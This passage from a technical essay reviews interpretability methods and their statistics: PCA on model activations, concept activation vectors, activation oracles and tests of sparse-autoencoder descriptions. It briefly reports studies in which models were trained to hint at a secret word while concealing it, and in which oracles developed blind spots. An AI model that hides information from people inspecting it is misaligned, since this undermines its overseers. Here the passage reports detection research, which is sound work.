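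The study does include a different baseline, in which Mallavarapu and Gu ran PCA on embeddings of the 30 texts instead of the model's activations. Precision fell to 38.4% and recall to 21.2%, and the judge's words mostly concerned length and shared vocabulary. They conclude that activations contain stylistic structure that the surface of the text doesn't reveal. They may well be right, since loose matching alone seems unlikely to produce such a gap. But a component of text embeddings can't steer the model, so the judge presumably had to read ordinary answers, which differ less than steered ones. Steering could therefore account for part of the gap. The question of length also remains open, because the baseline shows that the 30 answers varied in length, and nobody checked whether scores on the activation components rose with the number of words.

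DeepSeek-7B-Chat had a precision of 35.3%, about as bad as the text-only baseline. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that formatting dominates this model's first two components and that style lies in later ones. This is plausible, since components are ordered by variance alone, but they kept only two components and so could not check. Alternatively, the same value of α may push one model much harder than another, because activations differ in size between models. In either case, the judge supplied a word for every direction, and only the annotators' requests showed that most of those words were poor.

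### Using roles and traits as examples

We can rank concepts instead of texts along a direction if each concept has its own vector. The concepts' names then give us words for describing the direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Assistant Axis* to study the characters that chat models can play. Working with Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They had three models answer 240 questions in each role, under five instructions, and averaged the activations over the answers. Where a model played a role fully in some answers and only partly in others, they could make two vectors for that role. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model, on which they ran PCA.

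To describe a component, Lu and colleagues looked at its loadings, here the cosines between the component and each role's vector. In all three models, one end of the first component had roles like bard, trickster and ghost, and the other had roles like reviewer, analyst and consultant. They interpreted this component as distance from the model's default character, the helpful Assistant. They then checked this interpretation using answers that each model gave as itself. On a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, these answers were 0.03 from one end on the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end on the next nine. This check supports the interpretation much more strongly than the list of roles does, because it tested a prediction that could have failed.

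The other components were harder to name. For Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from swarm, hive and egregore (a kind of group mind) to teenager, amateur and procrastinator. Lu and colleagues call this "collective to individual", but "otherworldly to ordinary" would also fit these lists. They put question marks after their descriptions of the third component, and say that confirming any of these descriptions would take steering experiments and quantitative tests.

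Reading only a few items from each end is also risky. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using text that the chat version had written. The first components of the two versions had a cosine of 0.93, but only three of the ten most extreme roles, five from each end, were the same. The third components had a cosine of 0.83. In one version, the roles ran from archaeologist and composer to teacher and tutor, which Lu and colleagues tentatively describe as "solitary to relational". In the other, they ran from virus and avatar to mechanic and fool, which few readers would describe the same way. Comparing the loadings of all the roles is a better test of whether two components agree. Lu and colleagues did this between models and found correlations above 0.92 for the first component.

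The list of items also affects the components. Suppose a model has two independent directions, warmth and competence, and we collect 40 trait scales. Thirty are versions of warm–cold and ten are versions of clever–stupid. Each scale has a vector of length 1, and half of each kind point each way, so the average is zero. The first component is then warmth, with 30/40 = 75% of the variance, and the second is competence, with 25%. If we instead collect ten warmth scales and thirty competence scales from the same model, competence comes first with 75%.

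Lu and colleagues could find a component that looked "collective" only because their list of roles included several group minds. When they replaced the roles with 240 traits, the second component in Qwen and Llama ran from analytical to intuitive. The first component again seemed to separate the Assistant from other characters, with calm and methodical at one end and flippant and mercurial at the other. This makes the Assistant reading more credible, since it doesn't depend on one set of words. But Claude Sonnet 4 helped write both lists, and all three models played the same roles, so the agreement across lists and models is not entirely independent. Lu and colleagues think their roles probably miss some dimensions of character.

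In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) instead took their items from people, using an online quiz in which volunteers had rated fictional characters on 499 scales, such as cowardly–brave. For each scale, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday situations as characters from the two extremes, then subtracted the average activation for one end from that for the other. After filtering, they had 385 trait directions. The first component of these directions explained 37% of the variance, the second explained 22%, and no later component reached 10%.

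They named the components from the scales with the largest loadings. The first included knowledgeable–ignorant, vague–precise and deep–shallow, which they summarised as intellectual competence. The second, social warmth, included warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly and cruel–kind. The sign of a loading means little here because rewriting warm–cold as cold–warm reverses it. They therefore reported the scales without assigning them to either end of a component.

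The descriptions agree with earlier psychology. In 1968, Rosenberg and colleagues had people judge how similar trait words were, and found a social axis and an intellectual one. Such outside knowledge is valuable because nobody could have adjusted the 1968 result to fit a language model. It can also bias the describer, since a psychologist who knows about warmth and competence will easily see them in a long list of traits. The match with the 1968 axes was judged by reading the scales, not by a numerical comparison.

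Geng and colleagues compared the overall structure numerically. For every pair of scales, they calculated the correlation between the volunteers' ratings and the correlation between the model's two directions. Across 73,920 pairs, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.765, or 0.708 without the pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. The same ratings determined which characters the model played, which could make this result circular. But the correlation was still 0.635 without any character names on a smaller set of 220 scales, compared with 0.775 on the same scales with names. The model's traits seem to be organised much as people organise them, though this is stronger evidence for the overall arrangement than for the two words chosen for the components.

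The percentages depend more heavily on the selection of scales. Geng and colleagues removed scales about age, appearance and occupation, and those on which too few characters had extreme ratings. The model's training also affected which scales were usable. When they gave the model only a trait to act out, its responses often weren't harmful enough, and 18 of 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable responses at the harmful end. Naming a character solved this problem for all 54. If they had used only the trait, they would have lost a third of those scales, and a component about kindness and cruelty might have looked less important.

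Geng and colleagues also scored lines of dialogue by 256 characters whom they hadn't used to find the directions. The median correlation with human ratings over all 385 scales was 0.33. One failure was Denny Crane, a lawyer who speaks confidently although his mind is declining. He scored as focused and precise, so "sounds competent" may describe what the directions represent more accurately than "competent".

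### Training a model to describe activations

A researcher can train a language model to answer questions about activations in general instead of collecting examples for each direction. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) did this with a decoder, a copy of the model under study that receives activations in place of some of its input tokens. For example, the original model reads "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The decoder receives activations from this prompt and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and is trained to answer "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues built 16,732 sets of such training data, covering goals, personas and facts.

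Activations at the word "pirate" contain information about the word itself, so the decoder could easily learn to repeat the instruction without learning how it affects the model. For part of the training, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied activations only from "What color is the sky?" The model has already processed the instruction by then, so these activations still contain some information about it, but the decoder can no longer copy the word from the activations at that word.

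Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a broader mixture of about a million examples. These included yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the decoder had to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. The resulting "oracle" can also take a vector that doesn't come directly from a text, such as the difference between two activations. It adds the vector v to its own activation h in an early layer, using

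h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Dividing by ‖v‖ removes the vector's original length, so only its direction matters. This is convenient for a principal component, whose length is arbitrary anyway. A researcher could insert v and then −v, and ask what each represents, without choosing any examples. But the formula also scales up a tiny, meaningless difference until it is as strong as a real one.

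In the test closest to this use, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations on the same harmless prompt before and after extra training on a narrow kind of bad advice. The oracle identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, about as well as existing methods did. In another test, models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. At that accuracy, the oracle is more useful for suggesting descriptions than for confirming them.

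A principal component also differs from most of an oracle's training data, which consists of activations from real text. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding sparse-autoencoder latent directions to the training data, but the results were mixed and they left the directions out. More recent designs may be moving further from interpreting single directions. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer of a model as input, across as many as 2,048 tokens. This gives it more information for answering questions about a whole conversation, but it makes a single vector from one layer even less like its normal input.

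Further training on the subject of interest doesn't necessarily make an oracle better at reading activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from models with secret words could develop blind spots for particular concepts. The same paper describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which have one part that turns an activation into words and another that turns the words back into an activation. In principle, this makes it possible to check a description without knowing the correct answer in advance, because a description that leaves out something important should give a poor reconstruction.

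Vague answers are another problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes reducing invented answers by sampling several and keeping only those that agree. That should remove some random mistakes, but an oracle with a systematic error may give the same wrong answer every time.

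## How much a handful of examples can show

A description of a direction may fit every text someone has read and still fail on many others. The number it fails on depends on how they chose the texts, how many descriptions they considered and how stable the direction is.

### How many exceptions a small sample can hide

Suppose someone describes a direction as "formal writing", then draws ten new texts at random from those with above-average scores and finds that all ten are formal. If a fraction p of such texts were exceptions, the chance of drawing ten without an exception would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This is still about 5% when p is 0.26, so at the usual 95% confidence level we can't rule out an exception rate of 26%. For n texts, the upper limit is

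p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. They warn against inferring from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The table also gives the limit when one text is an exception.

| Texts drawn at random | Upper limit with no exceptions | Upper limit with one exception |
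|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Even these limits don't apply to top-activating examples, because they aren't drawn at random. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts, and a description fits all of the top 100 but only half of the other 900. The description fails on 45% of the texts, but someone who reads only the top ten will see no exceptions. If ten texts were drawn at random from the 1,000, all ten would fit only about once in 400 tries.

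The limit also fails if the description came from the same ten texts, since nobody would have proposed a description that didn't fit them. Related texts are also a problem, because ten extracts from two long documents may provide little more evidence than two independent texts would.

### Descriptions that fit by chance

A reader comparing five high-scoring texts with five low-scoring ones can consider hundreds of properties, such as length, tense, politeness or whether the text contains a question. Some will match the split by luck. If a yes/no property holds for exactly five of the ten texts, there are 252 possible sets of five, and two of them match the split perfectly: the five high-scoring texts and the five low-scoring ones. An unrelated property of this kind therefore has a 2/252, or 0.8%, chance of a perfect match. Among 500 such properties, we should expect about four perfect matches,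 and if the properties are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is 98%.

Thirty texts can be split into a top half and a bottom half in about 155 million ways. An unrelated property has about a 1 in 78 million chance of matching the split perfectly in either direction, so a search through 500 such properties will almost certainly find no perfect match.

But readers usually forgive some exceptions, which makes chance matches much more common. If eight out of ten texts are enough, the probability rises from 0.8% to 21%, and about 100 of the 500 properties will pass. With thirty texts and the same 80% standard, the probability is 0.28%, so one or two will pass. Thirty texts are still far better than ten, but accepting exceptions loses much of the advantage.

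None of this helps with a confound, such as length in a collection where most formal texts are long. Suppose "formal" fits the split perfectly, and formality and length agree in 95% of texts. The label "long" will then fit every text in a sample of ten 60% of the time, and every text in a sample of thirty 21% of the time. On average it will fit about 28 of the thirty, and most readers would accept a label that fits that well.

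### Why a direction can separate almost any small set of texts

The choice of direction allows a similar freedom. A straight line can split three points in a plane into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. More generally, a flat boundary in d dimensions can produce every split of d + 1 points, as long as they don't all lie on one such boundary, but it can never produce every split of d + 2 points.

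An activation has thousands of dimensions, so with only thirty texts we can usually find a direction that separates them into any two groups, or even one that gives each text an exact score we choose. The thirty activations form the rows of a table X, and the scores we want form a list y. We need a direction w for which Xw = y, which is thirty equations in thousands of unknowns. A solution always exists if no row is a linear combination of the others. We could therefore find a direction that ranks the texts by their authors' shoe sizes, even if the model has no information about shoe sizes.

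This freedom disappears slowly as the number of texts grows. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that if we assign 2d points in d dimensions to two groups by coin flips, some flat boundary through the origin will separate the groups half of the time. So with 3,000 dimensions, we could still separate 6,000 randomly labeled texts half of the time.

A probe that classifies its thirty training texts perfectly provides almost no evidence that the model represents the property. Only its accuracy on other texts is informative. A principal component is less flexible because it is calculated without using the property. If somebody named a property in advance and the first component then split thirty texts exactly by it, chance would be a very poor explanation.

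### Unstable principal components

Principal components have a different weakness, which is that another sample may give quite different ones. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a limit on the error. If θ is the angle between a component computed from a sample and the true one, then

sin θ ≤ 2E / gap

Here E is the size of the error in the sample's covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances that PCA uses. The gap is the difference between the component's true variance and the closest true variance among the other components. If the gap is small, the limit is useless even when we have estimated the variances fairly well.

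Suppose tone and length are uncorrelated in the population, with variances of 3 and 1, so that the first component is pure tone. In our sample of thirty texts, they have a covariance of 0.2 by chance, which is not unusual for a sample that size. If the sample is otherwise accurate, its first component will be about 6° from tone, within the theorem's limit of 12°. If the variances were instead 1.1 and 1.0, the same covariance would turn the first component 38° from tone, making it a substantial mixture of tone and length. The formula would then give sin θ ≤ 4, which rules out no angle because a sine can't exceed 1. In another sample, length might vary more than tone, and the two components would swap places.

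When two components have similar variances, the plane they span can be stable even if neither component is. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, call this subspace consistency. In such cases, it makes sense to describe the plane, or look for a better pair of axes within it, before naming each component.

High dimension makes matters worse because small amounts of noise in thousands of directions add up. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, study data with one true component of fixed strength plus equal noise in every direction. They prove that the sample component converges to the true one only if the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples goes to zero. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula for how close the two will be in large problems of this kind:

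cos² θ = (ω² − c) / (ω² + cω)

In this formula, c is the number of dimensions per example, and ω is the extra variance along the true component divided by the noise variance in a single direction. If ω² is less than c, the cosine is zero, so the sample component is essentially unrelated to the true one. The next table gives the cosine for activations with 3,000 dimensions.

| Strength ω | Share of total variance | 30 texts | 300 texts | 3,000 texts |
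|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.2% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With thirty texts, a component must account for roughly a quarter of all the variance before we can estimate it well. This is a rough guide, because the formula is meant for large samples and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

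Jung and Marron's results are more encouraging about dominant components. They show that when the number of examples is fixed and the number of dimensions grows, the leading component can still approach the true one if its variance is large enough compared with the rest. Most of the later components end up nearly at right angles to the true ones. In their real data, 56 lung samples with 2,530 gene measurements each, the first three components clearly separate the types of cancer. So PCA on a few texts can work when one difference dominates, which is another reason to collect texts that differ in few ways. The results also suggest trusting the second and later components less than the first.

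### Concept activation vectors

A researcher can check whether a direction tracks a human concept by comparing it with a direction calculated from examples of that concept. The best-known direction of this second kind is the concept activation vector (CAV), the classifier-based direction that Wenkmann and Garreau study. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it for image models in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), where the classifier distinguishes images of a concept, such as striped textures, from random images. About thirty concept images from a search engine were enough for some of their experiments.

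They then measure whether the concept affects a decision, such as classifying a photograph as a zebra. For each zebra photograph, they calculate whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise or lower the model's zebra score. The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of these photographs for which the step would raise the zebra score, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. A TCAV score of 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

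Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of images produces a CAV. To guard against meaningless results, they repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when they test several hypotheses.

This test accounts for chance variation in the random images, but every run uses the same concept images. Suppose we choose thirty images at random and call them a concept. Their average activation will differ slightly from the average over all images, and a CAV based on the difference between averages will keep pointing along that accidental difference, however often we replace the comparison images. The TCAV scores may then be consistent even though the thirty images represent no concept. If the scores have a standard deviation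 of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A stricter control would repeat the whole procedure with many random sets in place of the concept images and count how often they produce a result as strong as the real one.

Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem that a CAV's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, has the same limitation. The simplest version of the method subtracts the average activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. The concept average is a constant, so all the variance comes from the random average and equals T/N, where T is the total variance of the random examples' activations.

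If we also count the error from having drawn only n concept examples, and assume they vary as much as the random ones, the total error is T/n + T/N. With 50 concept examples and 50 random ones, this is 0.040T. Increasing the random examples to 5,000 reduces it only to 0.0202T, about half, and adding more can't bring it below 0.02T because the 50 concept examples alone contribute that much.

Wenkmann and Garreau ran experiments on images, tables of personal data, film reviews and models that combine images with text. They trained 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and measured how much the vectors varied. For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the difference of averages followed the theory almost exactly, with a variance of about 2.42/N at one layer. For the logistic classifier, the fitted curve was 4.02/N + 0.121. On that curve, going from 10 examples to 300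 cuts the variance by a factor of about four instead of thirty, so "roughly 1/N" overstates how fast the variance falls at these sample sizes. To get a stable direction, they advise using the difference of averages with as many random examples as possible.

By contrast, the variance of the TCAV score often levels off however large N becomes. The score counts only whether each effect is positive or negative. If the true effect on a photograph is almost zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip the effect's sign, and many such photographs may flip together because they share the same CAV. Averaging the scores from s independent runs reduces the variance by a factor of s. Other measures based on signs have the same problem. For example, the share of texts on the "formal" side of zero may be unstable even when the direction and the projection scores are stable.

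Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets generally made the CAV more stable. They note that a larger set can still represent the intended concept poorly.

### Searching through thousands of latents

Chance matches also occur when a researcher starts with a property and searches a sparse autoencoder's latents for one that matches it. If 32,768 latents all varied across ten texts, about 260 would perfectly separate a given five of the texts from the other five by chance. Most latents are inactive on any ten texts, so the real number would be smaller, but it could still exceed the number of latents that track the property.

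The simplest remedy is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of latents, giving about 0.0000015. No latent could pass this test with ten texts, because even perfect separation would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. Passing would take at least 24 texts, split evenly and separated perfectly. A researcher who wants a list of promising latents can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among the latents selected.

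Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a method called knockoffs. Enkhbayar ran a small model, Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled as positive or negative, and selected the 512 most active of 32,768 latents. Each selected latent was then paired with an artificial copy, or knockoff, designed to have the same correlations with the other latents. The knockoffs were generated without the sentiment labels, so they can't contain any information about sentiment beyond what the real latents provide.

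Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, real and artificial. Each latent's statistic W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For a latent that contributes nothing, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values is an estimate of how many large positive values are false. The method selects latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

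(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

In this experiment, t was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can therefore have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

This list is more principled than one made by picking latents that look good, but some of Enkhbayar's conclusions go too far. Enkhbayar treats the other 383 latents as carrying no relevant signal, but a latent can also miss the threshold because its effect is weak or because another latent has the same information. The average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but selecting for high W guarantees a gap of this kind. The 10% is also an average over repetitions, not a limit on the errors in this list. It depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents, and Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution. Latents can't be negative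 and are often exactly zero (one of the top ten was active on only 5% of the sentences), so the imitation may be poor.

The method isn't practical for thirty texts. This version needs more examples than latents, so the researcher would have to narrow the list to fewer than thirty latents without using the labels. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it also can't select fewer than ten latents at a 10% rate. It tests association, so a latent that tracks length could pass if positive reviews tended to be longer.

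A researcher with few labelled texts can search for a latent using some of them and test the best one on the rest. Suppose we use twenty texts to choose one latent and predict which group will have the higher values. If the latent then perfectly separates the remaining ten texts, five from each group, in the predicted direction, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 252, no matter how many latents we searched.

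### Resampling and refitting

We can estimate how much a direction depends on the sample by recomputing it on changed samples. In the bootstrap, we draw thirty texts from our thirty with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out, and then rerun the whole analysis. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for a direction learned from two classes. It uses 200 resamples that keep the class sizes fixed, compares the resulting vectors by cosine, and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles. For principal components, we should use the absolute cosine and check whether two components have swapped places.

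Bootstrap results can overstate stability because the resamples overlap. Two resamples of thirty texts share about 12 texts on average. Overlap also affects the experiment in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which compared vectors computed from part of a dataset with a vector computed from all 500 of its contrast pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9 and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95. But because the smaller sets were part of the 500, 100 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.45 even if the differences within pairs were pure noise. The measured cosines are much higher, so the vectors seem fairly stable, though probably less stable than the cosines suggest.

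Splitting the texts into halves avoids overlap but leaves only fifteen in each half. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used this check on directions from models that produce both images and text. Most directions had a cosine of at least 0.91 between halves, but some of the image directions for emotions and spatial relations had cosines between 0.45 and 0.84.

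*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is 0.020 for a model with 2,560 dimensions and 0.016 for one with 4,096. A cosine of 0.3 between halves is therefore far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 73°, so the two are hardly the same direction. Random directions are also too easy a comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so components from two unrelated sets of texts may well have a cosine above 0.3. Computing the cosine for a few such unrelated pairs gives a more realistic baseline.

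It also matters what is resampled. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. The researchers split the speakers into two halves and computed directions from each. Across the halves, the "angry" direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". "Happy" was no more distinct, at 0.60 and 0.59, while "sad" was clearly separate from every other emotion. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions in the full data came from the shared voices. Splitting the recordings at random would have hidden this by putting every speaker in both halves.

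For text, the equivalent is to resample whole authors, documents or prompts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses this approach, known as a cluster bootstrap, for statistics about pairs of mathematical structures. It resamples whole structures and recomputes each statistic from all the pairs between them, because pairs that share a structure aren't independent.

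A useful report of a direction found from thirty texts would give the median cosine across resamples, an interval around it and the unit of resampling. It could also give a measure of how similarly the resampled directions rank texts left out of the calculation. A description of a direction depends on this ranking, and two rather different vectors can sometimes rank texts alike. High agreement doesn't rule out a confound, because a confound in the original collection carries over to every resample.

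## Testing a description on new text

A researcher can test a description by giving it to a scorer (a person or language model that hasn't seen the original examples) and asking for predictions about new texts. Most work on such tests concerns sparse-autoencoder latents, but much of it also applies to principal components.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the scorer predicts how active a latent is at every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For example, one of EleutherAI's latents is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Given that description, a scorer would correctly predict activity only at "stop" in "Please don't stop the music", which gives a correlation of 1. If we add "The bus stop", where the scorer would again predict activity at "stop" but the latent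 is inactive, the correlation across all eight words falls to 0.65.

The broad description therefore scores well unless the test contains texts like the second one. This happened to researchers at OpenAI, who introduced simulation in 2023. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in their work the description "stop" scored well for a latent that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Studies have usually mixed top-activating extracts with random ones. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used only random extracts, scores fell considerably, although the learned latents still did better than the baselines.

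Detection is a simpler task, in which the scorer is given the description and a few short texts and predicts which texts activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues show it five texts at a time. In their example, the description is about the "tight end" position in American football, so the scorer should select a text about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

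In fuzzing, each text has some words marked, and the scorer predicts whether they are the words on which the latent is active. A sentence about football coaches with only the word "about" marked would be a wrong example, even though its subject matches the description.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

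The three scores can differ greatly for one latent. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline described one latent as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised words like "is" when they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because many texts contain "is" and the description didn't specify which of them would activate the latent. Another description, about web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to identify which part of each link was active. Running both detection and fuzzing takes little compute and shows whether a description has the right words but gets their contexts wrong.

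### How the inactive texts affect the score

Precision is the share of the scorer's selected texts that activate the latent. Recall is the share of the activating texts that the scorer selects. Suppose we test the "stop" latent on ten texts that activate it, seven with "don't stop" and three with "won't stop", and ten texts that don't activate it. The table compares two descriptions, assuming the scorer applies each one perfectly.

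| Description | Inactive texts | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Random | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% |
| "stop" | All contain "stop" | 10/20 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% | 10/20 = 50% |
| "don't stop" | Random | 7/7 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% | 17/20 = 85% |
| "don't stop" | All contain "stop" | 7/7 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% | 17/20 = 85% |

The broad description looks perfect and beats the narrow one when tested with random inactive texts, which rarely contain "stop". With harder texts, the broad description does no better than guessing. Choosing descriptions by their scores with random texts would therefore tend to favor ones that are too broad.

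High accuracy on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts can be misleading, because most latents are rarely active. In the text that Paulo and colleagues collected, most were active in less than 0.1% of it. A description that fits every active text and 1% of the others would average 99.5% accuracy on a test with 50 of each. But if the latent were active in 0.1% of 100,000 ordinary texts, the description would fit those 100 texts and 999 others, so its precision would be only about 9%.

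A harder test uses inactive texts that resemble the active ones. For each latent, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 texts that activate a latent with a similar direction but not the one being tested. It scores these separately from random texts, and uses different articles for writing descriptions and for testing them. Paulo and colleagues suggest a similar approach, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions couldn't distinguish a latent from its closest neighbours.

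The score also depends on how many texts of each kind the test contains. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a version from SAEBench, a set of tests, in which the scorer sees 4 active and 10 random texts. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would score 71%. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) avoids this by taking the harmonic mean of the share of active texts accepted and the share of inactive texts rejected. If a scorer gives the same answer every time, one of these shares is zero, so the mean is zero too.

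Small tests also give noisy scores for single latents. With ten active and ten inactive texts, guessing gives at least 15 correct answers about 2% of the time, so in a set of 100 meaningless descriptions, two would probably reach 75%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the collection of texts, the draw of examples, the describer and the wording of the description, and concluded that such choices dominate the variance in scores. A difference of a few points between two descriptions means little unless it recurs with newly drawn texts.

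### Latents that miss texts their description covers

A latent described as "harmful requests" might be active on only some harmful requests. The usual tests are unlikely to reveal this, because they compare texts on which the latent is already active with random inactive texts, which seldom include a harmful request.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short extracts that activated each latent. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the extracts without a description and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

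Tian and colleagues tested latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Chance may explain some of the 82. A latent that is active on 80% of suitable texts will miss at least half of a set of ten about 3% of the time, so about 44 latents would do so if all 1,347 were active at that rate. But such a latent would miss eight or more only about once in 13,000 sets, so chance can't plausibly explain the 23.

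The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared texts with a latent's original examples without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 83% of real activating texts to be indistinguishable from the examples, and 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent. This is good evidence that the failures were due to the latents rather than the texts, at least for the 62 generated texts in the check.

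A known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a more specific latent for algebra is active instead. This lets the dictionary rebuild the activation with fewer active latents. Larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which may be why Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in them.

The proportion of unreliable latents in the whole dictionary could well differ. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had too few examples or often stopped activating when the texts were shortened. This removed about 79% of the latents sampled from the largest dictionary and probably favoured simpler ones.

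### One description for many latents

A description can be accurate but fail to distinguish one latent from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had described by hand. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, including "plural nouns" for 101 latents, and 82% of the latents shared their description with at least one other.

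McCann also measured how much a description narrows down the choice of latent. Picking out one latent from 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. The descriptions supply 6.65 bits on average and leave 2.85, which is like guessing among about seven equally likely latents.

The number 101 probably overstates the confusion. Those latents come from two models and 18 layers, and we might expect information about plural nouns to pass through many layers. The experts had also described many latents from the same small area of grammar. But their notes include differences that the shared description leaves out. For example, some latents were active in algebra and others in scientific writing.

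Detection can't distinguish two latents that have the same description and are active on the same test texts. In McCann's proof, the scorer receives the same information for both latents and the correct answers are the same, so the scores must be equal. Real latents seldom match exactly, but two latents for plural nouns could both get high scores even if they differ in ways that matter.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether a description separates a latent from its neighbours, which are other latents active on many of the same texts. For each latent, we find several neighbours. We then pair a text that activates only the first latent with a text that activates only one of the neighbours, and ask which fits the first latent's description better. A score near 0.5 means that the description doesn't separate them. Using eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour would take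 roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann didn't test the method with a language model as scorer, so we don't yet know how well it works.

A simple way to test descriptions of principal components is to have a reader match unlabelled rankings of texts to the descriptions. If the reader can't tell which ranking matches "formal" and which matches "professional", one of those descriptions needs to be more specific.

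### Untrained models and random directions

If descriptions score well even for a model that has learned nothing, a good score can't be evidence that the model has learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each trained model, on the same model before training, and on versions whose learned weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

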